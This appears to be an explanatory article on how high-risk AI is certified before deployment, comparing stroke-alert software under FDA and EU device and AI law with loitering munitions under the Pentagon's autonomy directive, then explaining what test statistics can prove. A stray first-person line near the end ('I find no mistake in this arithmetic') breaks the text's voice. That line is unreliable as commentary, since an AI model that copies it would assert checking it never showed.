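# Certifying high-risk AI before deployment in healthcare and defence: regulators, auditors and review panels

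## What certification before deployment means

Certification before deployment means checking a product against stated requirements before anyone relies on it, and having someone other than the maker confirm in writing that it meets them. In the United States, makers of children's products and radio transmitters already face such checks. Makers of AI systems also face them where an error can injure or kill, as with software that helps doctors read scans or helps armed forces find and strike targets. The steps are roughly the same in medicine and defence, and the main difference is who does the checking. Outsiders check medical products under product-safety law, while a defence ministry mostly judges weapons it is buying itself.

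The rules in both sectors were changing in 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties that the EU's AI Act attaches to "high-risk" systems, which include the law's main safety requirements. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) 90 days to update the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The memorandum's date comes from *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

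### A stroke alert and a loitering munition

A blockage in one of the brain's large arteries causes many strokes, and faster treatment may limit the damage. Ordinarily, the patient waits for a radiologist to read the scan and call a specialist. ContaCT, a program from Viz.ai, is meant to shorten that wait. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allowed it onto the market on 13 February 2018 as the first product of its type.

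Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a reproduction of the FDA's decision summary, describes how the program works. The hospital takes a CT angiogram, a scan in which injected dye shows up the blood vessels, and a copy goes automatically to a server. The program traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the dye-filled stretch is shorter than a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres, the program sends an alert to a specialist's phone. Meanwhile, the radiologist reads the scan as usual. The program doesn't mark the image or remove any patient from the queue.

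The FDA reported that Viz.ai tested the program on 300 stored scans and compared its output with readings by two neuroradiologists. Half of the scans showed a blockage. According to Innolitics' digest of the data, the program detected 87.8% of the blockages (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and correctly left 89.6% of the scans without one unflagged. In 44 cases that it flagged correctly, the alert went out an average of about 7 minutes after the scan, compared with 59 minutes by the ordinary route.

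The military example is a loitering munition. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines these as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensors to hover over an area, detect a target and explode into it. Many carry some form of automatic target recognition, software that picks out likely targets, such as tanks, in camera or other sensor feeds. CSIS describes such software as already routine in Ukraine.

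Makers advertise most loitering munitions as weapons under human control. The system designates a target, and an operator authorises the strike and can still call it off over a radio link. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired, argue that reliance on sensors may leave the operator's control over a given strike "more nominal than meaningful". They concede that there is too little public data to establish how good that control is.

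### Five terms that people confuse

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint publication of the two main international standards bodies.

Testing means using a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics of a thing. The study of 300 scans was a test. It produced a figure of 87.8%, but the procedure could not determine whether that was good enough.

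An audit is broader and often less hands-on. The auditor gathers information about a product, process or management system and judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An auditor assessing Viz.ai might examine how the company records faults and controls changes to its code, without running the program on a scan.

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product meets the requirements that apply to it. Tests and audits are parts of this process, and a product can fail it. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines the term more narrowly, by reference to that law's requirements for high-risk systems. Neither definition requires an outside assessor, so a company's check of its own product also counts.

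ISO/IEC defines certification as a statement by an independent third party that a product has been shown to fulfil the requirements. The standard calls such a statement a declaration when the maker issues it, but has no term for one issued by the buyer, although this is the usual case in defence. In everyday speech, "certification" covers a written statement from any body other than the maker, and this wider sense is more useful for comparing hospitals with armies. In either sense, the statement conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

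The European Union defines the CE marking as the maker's own indication that a system meets the law. The marking is not itself a certificate, but for riskier products an independent body must issue one before the maker applies the marking. Methinks Stroke Suite, a stroke-alert program that hospitals used in the multicentre study *CATalyze-AI*, carries the marking.

Authorisation to use is a decision by someone with the power to make it, such as a regulator who lets a product be sold, a hospital that starts using it, or a ministry that sends a weapon to its units. These decision-makers can weigh factors a certificate doesn't cover, such as how badly users need the product and what they would use instead. They can also authorise use with some checks left out. The Pentagon's second-in-command may waive the senior-level review of an autonomous weapon in case of "urgent military need", according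 to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

### Who may assess, and what they stand to gain

The maker knows the product best and can check it most cheaply, but it earns nothing from the product until it passes. Hiring a consultant does not remove this conflict of interest, because under the ISO/IEC definitions an outside firm that works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as the maker.

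Regulators in many industries still accept a maker's word. According to Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a maker's declaration is generally used when failure would do little harm, when the penalties for selling a faulty product are suitable, or when there is a working way to remove it from the market. The harm from a missed stroke or a misdirected military strike is not small, so any case for self-declaration would have to rest on penalties and recalls, though a recall can't help after a munition has exploded.

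A buyer has good reason to test a product thoroughly, because it has to live with a bad one. But the buyer also wanted the product, perhaps urgently, and the people harmed by an error may have had no part in the purchase. Patients do not choose their hospital's software, and civilians near a target have even less say in the choice of weapon.

An independent third party has no stake in a product's sale or use. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risk from non-compliance among the situations that suit third-party testing. Carnahan and Phelps reason that a certifier's decision may deserve more confidence because it has to be impartial and free of commercial and financial pressure. Their argument rests on how certifiers are supposed to behave, without measuring whether they do. The maker commonly chooses and pays the certifier, so a strict certifier may lose clients. A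 lax one may lose its reputation, though probably much later. Accreditation, in which another body checks the certifier's competence and impartiality, is part of the remedy.

ISO/IEC also separate independence, which is freedom from someone else's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. The distinction matters because a certifier can be legally independent of a company and still want to keep the company's business.

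Government is hard to place in this scheme. ISO/IEC group regulators with buyers, as bodies that represent users' interests. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* puts government in a separate fourth category because of its "unique role" in regulation. NIST's approach is better for AI, because ISO/IEC's gives the FDA and the Pentagon the same label. The Pentagon buys and uses the munitions it judges, while the FDA neither buys nor uses ContaCT.

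Even a regulator that buys nothing faces pressure, because it can expect blame for letting a dangerous product through or for delaying a useful one. Both concerns appear in the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the order that added ContaCT's category to the federal regulations. The agency said its classification would provide a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and would also improve access to innovation by reducing regulatory burdens.

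### From classification to use

Carnahan and Phelps describe a sequence of evidence, decision, statement of conformity and surveillance. Regulated sectors classify the system first, because its classification determines how much evidence the maker will need and who will examine it. The five steps are therefore to classify the system, gather evidence, have someone examine it, decide, and monitor the system in use.

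Classification depends largely on what the maker says the product is for, which EU law calls its "intended purpose". In the United States, a new kind of device starts in class III, the strictest class, whatever its actual risk, until the FDA reclassifies it. The FDA moved ContaCT to class II on the understanding that the program only notifies a specialist and doesn't change the normal reading of scans. The same code, sold as a tool for ruling out strokes, would not have fit that category.

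The Pentagon classifies weapons by the role of the operator, not by how advanced the technology is. The Congressional Research Service describes three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human-supervised weapon, the operator can watch and halt an engagement. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

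A loitering munition that waits for an operator's approval looks semi-autonomous. It is less clear whether approving a target proposed by the software counts as selecting it, and even less clear how to classify the munition when its radio link fails. The Washington Times (2026) reported such a dispute over LUCAS, an American attack drone that can finish its route under jamming and carry out a lethal strike without human oversight. Senator Mark Kelly wanted a clear answer before the military fielded more such systems. A member of the team that developed the 2023 directive told the newspaper that LUCAS is not an autonomous weapon.

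As evidence for stroke alerts, the FDA asks for test protocols that the maker fixed in advance, and for enough cases from each important patient group and type of imaging equipment to estimate performance separately for each. For weapons, the Pentagon wants tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The military problem is harder in at least this respect, because the system must work against someone trying to defeat it. A munition must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or request input from the operator.

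More evidence does not help if the requirements leave out the dangerous part of the system. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element may be unsafe.

An examiner then has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. For ContaCT, the decision summary in Innolitics' *DEN170073* gives an argument based on consequences. A correct alert brings the specialist in sooner, while a false one takes a little of the specialist's time. If the program misses a blockage, the radiologist still finds it in the ordinary way, so the patient is no worse off than without the software. This argument is good as long as everyone keeps working as if the software were not there. It is less convincing about false alerts, because the FDA's own list of risks includes the chance that an alert pushes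 other patients' scans down the queue.

The decision can be a plain yes or no, but it often comes with conditions. The FDA took about four and a half months to decide on Viz.ai's request and restricted the product to prescription use. Its decision also gave competitors a shorter route to clearance, since they can now apply by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. At the Pentagon, senior officials have to approve a covered weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

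Watching the system in use tests all the earlier assumptions. ISO/IEC define surveillance as the systematic repetition of assessment to keep a statement of conformity valid, and the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it. Four years after ContaCT's approval, the FDA sent hospitals a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). Reports had suggested that some providers did not know these programs are meant only to prioritise cases. The agency reminded them that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage, and warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It added that performance in clinics may not match the pre-approval data. The reassuring argument about missed blockages therefore depended on people using the program as intended.

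This last step is harder for a munition, because the weapon destroys itself when it works, often where nobody on the user's side can inspect the result. The January 2023 directive requires a system to be tested again if the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning. That rule covers known changes but does not help much with errors that nobody noticed.

### Why medicine and defence went different ways

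Few of the hospitals that buy a medical product could test it properly, and their patients cannot test it at all. Lawmakers have therefore given outside bodies the job of assessing products before they are sold. In the EU this is often a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, and in the United States it is the FDA. Much of the reasoning behind their decisions is public, so anyone can look up, for example, how many blockages ContaCT missed in its main study.

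The state sets the requirement for a weapon, pays for it, judges the results and then uses it. The EU AI Act does not apply to purely military systems. International law obliges many states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but each does its own check. The law of war applies to every weapon, so the Washington Times slightly overstated the case when it wrote in March 2026 that no rules except the Pentagon's own govern the use of AI weapons in lethal operations. Congress also requires the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive and of waivers, and to report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These duties let legislators follow what the Pentagon approves, but they do not give anyone outside it the power to refuse approval.

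There are real arguments for leaving the judgement with the buyer. A ministry knows the conditions in which its forces will fight, and its own soldiers are in danger if a munition picks the wrong target. It also has a reason for secrecy, since publishing when target recognition fails would show enemies how to hide from it. But secrecy keeps outsiders from finding out whether the ministry judged well. Bode and Watts urge states to release more technical detail about how operators control these weapons, including, where appropriate, details of the operators' training.

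## Which systems must be certified

An AI system goes to an assessor only if a rule puts it in a category that requires assessment. In Europe, the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745, the MDR) together determine which medical AI systems fall into such a category. The United States has a single device statute, which exempts some software. Armed forces first ask whether the system is a weapon.

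### Two routes to high-risk status in the EU

To be high-risk under the Act, software must first be an AI system, which roughly means that it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. It can then qualify as high-risk in either of two ways.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment. The listed laws include the MDR and the IVDR (2017/746), which covers tests on samples such as blood.

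A stroke-alert program sold on its own is itself the product, so it meets the first condition. When AI is one part of a larger device, whether it counts as a "safety component" can be disputed. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the definition of that term because lawmakers thought the old wording might cover too many systems. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A system used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify.

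Under the new definition, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker intended. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that tunes a household gas appliance to burn efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if a fault could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. The Commission also counts missed detections, false alarms, delays and gradual loss of performance as failures. Much of the AI inside a ventilator or an infusion pump could hurt a patient in one of these ways, so the new definition will probably exclude few medical functions.

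The other route is Annex III, the European Union's list of sensitive uses. In health, it covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching ambulances, or triage emergency patients. It also covers systems that decide who gets public healthcare services and those that price health insurance.

The law firm Osborne Clarke reviews the Commission's draft examples in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). A system that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. A system that infers from a patient's gait whether a disease is at an early or advanced stage is also high-risk, because it sorts people by biometric data. Tools that manage appointments or transcribe emergency calls are not high-risk. If one module of a larger system has a listed use, the whole system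 is high-risk.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adding a human reviewer does not affect the classification of an Annex III system because it does not change the system's purpose. The Act does, however, require human involvement once a system is high-risk. A maker can avoid the high-risk classification only under Article 6(3), by concluding that its system poses no significant risk despite being listed. It must document that assessment and register the system.

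Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, called notified bodies, so the maker of a hospital queue-ranking tool that isn't a medical device checks its own product. If the tool is also a medical device, the 2026 amendment directs the maker to use the assessment procedure under device law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. Those requirements start to apply in December 2027 for Annex III systems and in August 2028 for regulated products.

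### Device classes and Rule 11

Whether a medical device meets the second condition in Article 6(1) depends on its class. The MDR has four classes, and its Rule 11 classifies software, starting from the decisions the software informs and the harm those decisions could do.

| What the software is for | Class | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing diagnosis or treatment, where the decision could cause death or irreversible decline | III | Yes |
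| Informing diagnosis or treatment, where the decision could cause serious decline or lead to surgery | IIb | Yes |
| Informing other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| Monitoring vital signs, where a change could mean immediate danger | IIb | Yes |
| Monitoring other bodily processes | IIa | Yes |
| Any other medical purpose | I | Usually no |

Most medical AI is meant to support diagnosis and treatment. In *EU Rethinks How to Regulate AI in Medical Devices*, the law firm Hogan Lovells therefore expects most AI devices to fall in class IIa or higher, which would also make them high-risk under the AI Act.

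It is less clear whether class I software is high-risk. Osborne Clarke suggest that its maker cannot avoid high-risk status by relying on self-certification. That is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1), which requires a third-party assessment for a system to be high-risk. The European Commission treats self-assessment as equivalent where a law allows it only for makers that follow harmonised standards, the technical standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. Some toys fall under such a law. But Osborne Clarke point out that the MDR has no such condition, so ordinary class I software does not seem to become high-risk by this route.

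The overlap between the two laws may not last. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where hardly any of the AI Act applies directly. Hogan Lovells reported that most observers expected lawmakers to agree, but the July 2026 amendment moved only machinery. A separate revision of the device rules could still change where devices fall in the Act and how software is classified.

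### American classes and exemptions

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA assigns each device to one of three classes. Class I covers low-risk products under basic controls, and most of them need no FDA review before sale. Class II adds special controls for the type of device, such as the tests required for software that flags possible strokes. Class III covers devices that sustain life or carry the greatest risks, and their makers must prove safety and effectiveness to the FDA before selling them.

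Congress took some software out of the device definition in 2016. Clinical decision support, meaning software that advises a professional about a patient, is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
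- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

ContaCT fails the first condition because it analyses scans. The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to modern AI, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. The FDA also doubts that a clinician can independently review the reasoning when a decision is urgent.

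In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that relaxed its reading of the exemption. The 2022 guidance had required software to offer a range of options, so software that gave a single recommendation counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency can withdraw this enforcement policy more easily than Congress can change the statute.

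The FDA also revised its policy on wellness products, which are low-risk and encourage a healthy lifestyle without claiming to treat or diagnose disease. A wristband that estimates blood pressure through the skin can now fall under this policy if its readings are used only for wellness. It becomes a medical device if the maker advertises it for detecting high blood pressure.

### The military exclusion and dual use

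Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act does apply to a system sold for both military and civilian purposes. If an army lends a military system to a civilian rescue service, the Act applies to that use, and whoever puts the system to the new use must make sure it complies. The Act does not apply to an army's use of a civilian product for purely military purposes.

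No other EU law classifies military systems in place of the Act. In international law, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its member states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The treaty does not define these terms, so each state decides what they cover. A missile is plainly a weapon, but software that helps a commander choose targets could be a means of warfare, part of a method, or neither.

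The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, it exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. An unarmed surveillance drone that finds targets for someone else to attack is therefore outside the directive.

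### Ranking the wounded for evacuation

Suppose a company builds software that helps medics decide which casualties to evacuate first by helicopter. It reads each casualty's heart rate and blood oxygen from sensors, adds the medic's notes, and ranks them by urgency. The medic can change the order.

If the company sells it to European ambulance services, the software is a medical device, because it informs decisions about treatment. A wrong ranking could kill someone, so the wording of Rule 11 points to class III. Class III devices need assessment by a notified body, which makes the software high-risk under Article 6(1). It is also an emergency triage system under Annex III. Both results hold even though the medic can change the order. The company has to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, but in a single assessment.

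If the company sells the software only to armies, for military use, the AI Act no longer applies. The software would still need a notified body's certificate as a medical device, because the MDR's list of excluded products does not mention military equipment, but the notified body would not apply the AI Act's requirements. If the company also sells the same version to civilian customers, the AI Act applies again.

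American device law reaches the same result more directly. The exemption for decision support doesn't apply because the software analyses patterns from sensors and its user has very little time. The FDA would treat it as a device even though the patients are soldiers.

The software is not a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply, and a state would have little reason to review it under Article 36. But the law of war still limits how the software may work. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A version that favoured soldiers who could soon fight again, or ranked wounded prisoners last, would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The weapons reviewers, who know the law of war, would not see the software, and a medical assessor might never look for this problem because it does not make the software any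 less accurate at the task the maker set.

### When the maker writes the intended purpose

The evacuation software is easy to classify because its maker openly states its purpose. But makers have an incentive to describe their products in words that put them in the category with the lightest requirements. One company can describe its product as "supporting wellbeing" while a competitor with much the same code writes "detecting depression".

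The European Commission tries to limit this in its draft guidelines. It considers advertising, contracts and technical documents as well as the instructions, and it does not accept an exclusion in the terms of service if the marketing promotes the excluded use. If a maker presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. The maker still makes the first assessment, under the supervision of national authorities.

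General chatbots are the hardest case. People ask them about symptoms, drug doses and whether to go to hospital, and the answers can do as much harm as those of a certified device. But a chatbot sold as a general assistant has no stated medical purpose, so it generally does not count as a medical device in America or Europe. That is why it falls outside the FDA's reach; the American exemption for decision support covers only advice to professionals.

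The Commission's broad reading of purpose closes only part of this gap. It could bring a chatbot into Annex III if the maker's materials leave room for emergency triage, and Osborne Clarke think a chatbot that assesses the urgency of mental health crises could be covered. But it cannot make the chatbot high-risk through Article 6(1), because that route depends on device law, and the Commission says explicitly that the AI Act does not extend the product laws to things they did not already cover. A chatbot that discusses a patient's chest pain at length, without sorting emergency patients, may therefore fall under neither route.

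Responsibility can also move to the user. A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients changes its intended purpose, and under Article 25 the hospital takes on the duties of a maker. The original company normally has to help by handing over technical documents and explaining known weaknesses. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, it does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital could then be responsible for certifying a system it cannot fully inspect.

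### Is targeting software a weapon?

If the evacuation software ranked enemy vehicles for attack instead of wounded soldiers for rescue, medical law would no longer apply. It is unclear whether Directive 3000.09 would apply, because the software itself does not fire anything. If an officer approves each target and a separate missile strikes it, the missile appears to be a semi-autonomous weapon and the software a planning tool.

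This question became urgent in June 2026, when the presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive. The armed forces already relied on such software. In March the Pentagon had given permanent programme status to Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as built for intelligence and targeting.

CSIS want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. They point out that the directive already defines autonomy by what a system does, not by its physical form, so such software could meet the definition by commanding other weapons. Officials who examine only the drone that carries out the order miss the software that made the decision. CSIS add that the memorandum treats AI as a stack of layers and requires people to be able to monitor and correct the AI systems, not just the munitions. They want the Pentagon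 to field such software faster, with mature evaluation built around it.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in Just Security, argues that the existing categories are workable but vague in borderline cases, and need only a lighter revision. For example, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. If a drone swarm arrives 20 minutes later and the tanks have scattered, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers attacking them one by one, and new rules on software would not resolve this.

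Just Security also stress that autonomy depends on how a force uses a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to engage. This is a problem for CSIS's proposed wording, which covers any agent "capable of" selecting and engaging targets alone. Read literally, it would make the Altius an autonomous weapon even when an operator approves every strike.

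The two sides are closer than the headline implies. Just Security concedes that nobody knows how the current directive applies to AI agents that plan operations and propose targets, and wants the update to settle this. The difficulty is software that makes recommendations for a human to approve. CSIS's formal definition would exclude it because the operator still intervenes. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include this software and perhaps much mapping and intelligence software. The directive's rules on testing and retesting would then apply to all of it, a heavy burden for software that developers may update every few weeks.

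Excluding recommendation software is also risky, because the directive's tests would never measure how often its lists are wrong, and an officer who has seconds to approve each item may add little judgement of their own. EU law is stricter about the medical equivalent, classing software that ranks emergency patients as high-risk even if a nurse approves every decision. The Pentagon could likewise require tests of any software that proposes targets, without calling it an autonomous weapon. This would address CSIS's main concern and leave the existing weapon categories intact.

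## What testing before deployment can prove

Testing targeting software, like testing a stroke-alert program, produces a count of right and wrong answers on a limited set of cases. An assessor has to infer from that count how the system will perform on untested cases. From a few hundred cases, the assessor can learn something useful about common errors, but very little about a failure that happens once in a million uses.

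### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose a hospital runs a stroke-alert program on 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a blockage. Sensitivity is the share of blockages the program flags, and specificity is the share of clear scans it doesn't flag. If both are 90%, the program flags 9 of the 10 blockages. It also flags 99 of the 990 clear scans, so only 9 of its 108 alerts are correct.

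That share, about 8%, is the positive predictive value, the chance that a positive result is correct. It depends on the program and also on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the patients:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If prevalence rises from 1% to 20%, the same program's positive predictive value rises from 8% to 69%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a negative result is correct, falls from 99.9% to 97.3%.

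Makers often include a much higher share of patients with the disease in their studies than a hospital sees, because a random sample would contain few strokes. Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO* gives the figures for a second stroke-alert program. Of its 400 test scans, 217 showed a blockage, and the program had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 87.4%, so about 89% of its alerts were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only 44% of alerts would be right in a hospital where one scan in ten shows a blockage.

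The arithmetic also applies to target recognition. If 1 in 100 vehicles in an area is a tank, and software has 90% sensitivity and specificity, 11 of every 12 vehicles it flags as tanks will be something else. An operator who approves the software's proposed targets would have to catch all of those errors.

A single accuracy figure hides these differences. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who reverses the numbers reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found it by weighting the results for cats and dogs to match that ratio.

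### Confidence intervals and small subgroups

Luck affects even a well-chosen sample. If a program detects 90 of 100 strokes, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 90%, but a somewhat better or worse program could easily have had the same score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. There are several such methods. The Wilson method, a common choice for proportions, gives these results:

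| Strokes in the test | Strokes detected | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

Halving the width of the interval around the sensitivity estimate takes about four times as many scans that show a stroke. Adding scans without a stroke does not narrow it, because they are used only to estimate specificity.

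ContaCT's sensitivity was slightly lower than StrokeSENS's, but its interval of 81.2% to 92.5% overlaps most of StrokeSENS's interval of 85.3% to 93.5%. A hospital could not choose between them on that evidence, especially as the two makers tested their products on different scans.

The top row of the table shows why it is hard to measure sensitivity in subgroups. A study of 100 strokes might include only 10 in patients under 45. If the program detects 9 of them, its true sensitivity in this group could still be as low as 60%, which would mean missing two strokes in five.

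Small groups can also make a program look worse or better than it is. Suppose a program detects 90% of strokes in every kind of patient, and an assessor splits the 100 strokes into ten groups of 10. There is about an even chance that at least one group will show a sensitivity of 70% or less. But a program that really detects only 70% of strokes in some group has about a 15% chance of detecting at least 9 of that group's 10. The usual remedy is to choose the important groups before the study, recruit extra patients from the small ones, and weight the results when calculating an overall figure.

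### Counting trials without a failure

Some failures, such as a munition attacking after its operator has called it off, are unacceptable even if they happen once in a thousand uses. If testing produces no such failure, the tester still has to work out how much that proves.

Suppose that every trial has the same probability of failure, *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of *p* would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

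(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. At 100 trials a day, those tests would take three days, a month and 82 years.

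A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The maker cannot fix the fault and still count the earlier trials, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Even a system ten times better than required, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials and so not passing the test.

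In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies' tests of AI models with harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 requests, the tester can claim only that the model's rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass such a test 59% of the time.

The choice of 95% is a convention, and Kaur argues that the stakes should determine the standard of proof. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and thinks the system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, which is unacceptable, or 1 in 2,000, which is acceptable. By Kaur's calculation, the regulator should want 9,204 trials without a failure before it approves the system, about three times the conventional number.

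### The classic argument about very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Their best-known target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

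In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for reliability of this order. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of 114 years.

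One possible shortcut is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target failure rate, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team to handle.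 Proving that failures coincide rarely enough would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from a test record with no failures. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. They doubt that a good development method can make up for this limited evidence. If a method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, an assessor with no other information can be 11/12, or 92%, confident that the eleventh will succeed. Mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

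I find no mistake in this arithmetic.

 

How much the limits of testing matter depends on the reliability a system needs. Littlewood and Strigini observe that surgery is already error-prone, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce the risk. They add that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, because armed forces accept some danger from their own equipment in return for protection from the enemy. Testing can feasibly demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for a program that reads stored scans, but doing so for a munition is much more expensive if every live trial destroys one.

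### Design evidence, simulation and restricted use

One reply is that assessors rarely begin with no knowledge of a system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, take the example of a self-driving car whose maker wants to show it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so under the 3/*p* rule the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

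Suppose that evidence about the design already justifies 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. That is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence is odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. Zhao and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this starting point and find that 69 million miles are enough. With only 10% initial confidence, the car needs 476 million miles, more than under the ordinary rule.

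The reduction in testing is therefore only as sound as the reasons for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest these could come from a simple backup without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional methods. A munition could have a similar backup that breaks off the attack. A backup for a stroke-alert program is harder to think of, because failing to send an alert is itself the dangerous error.

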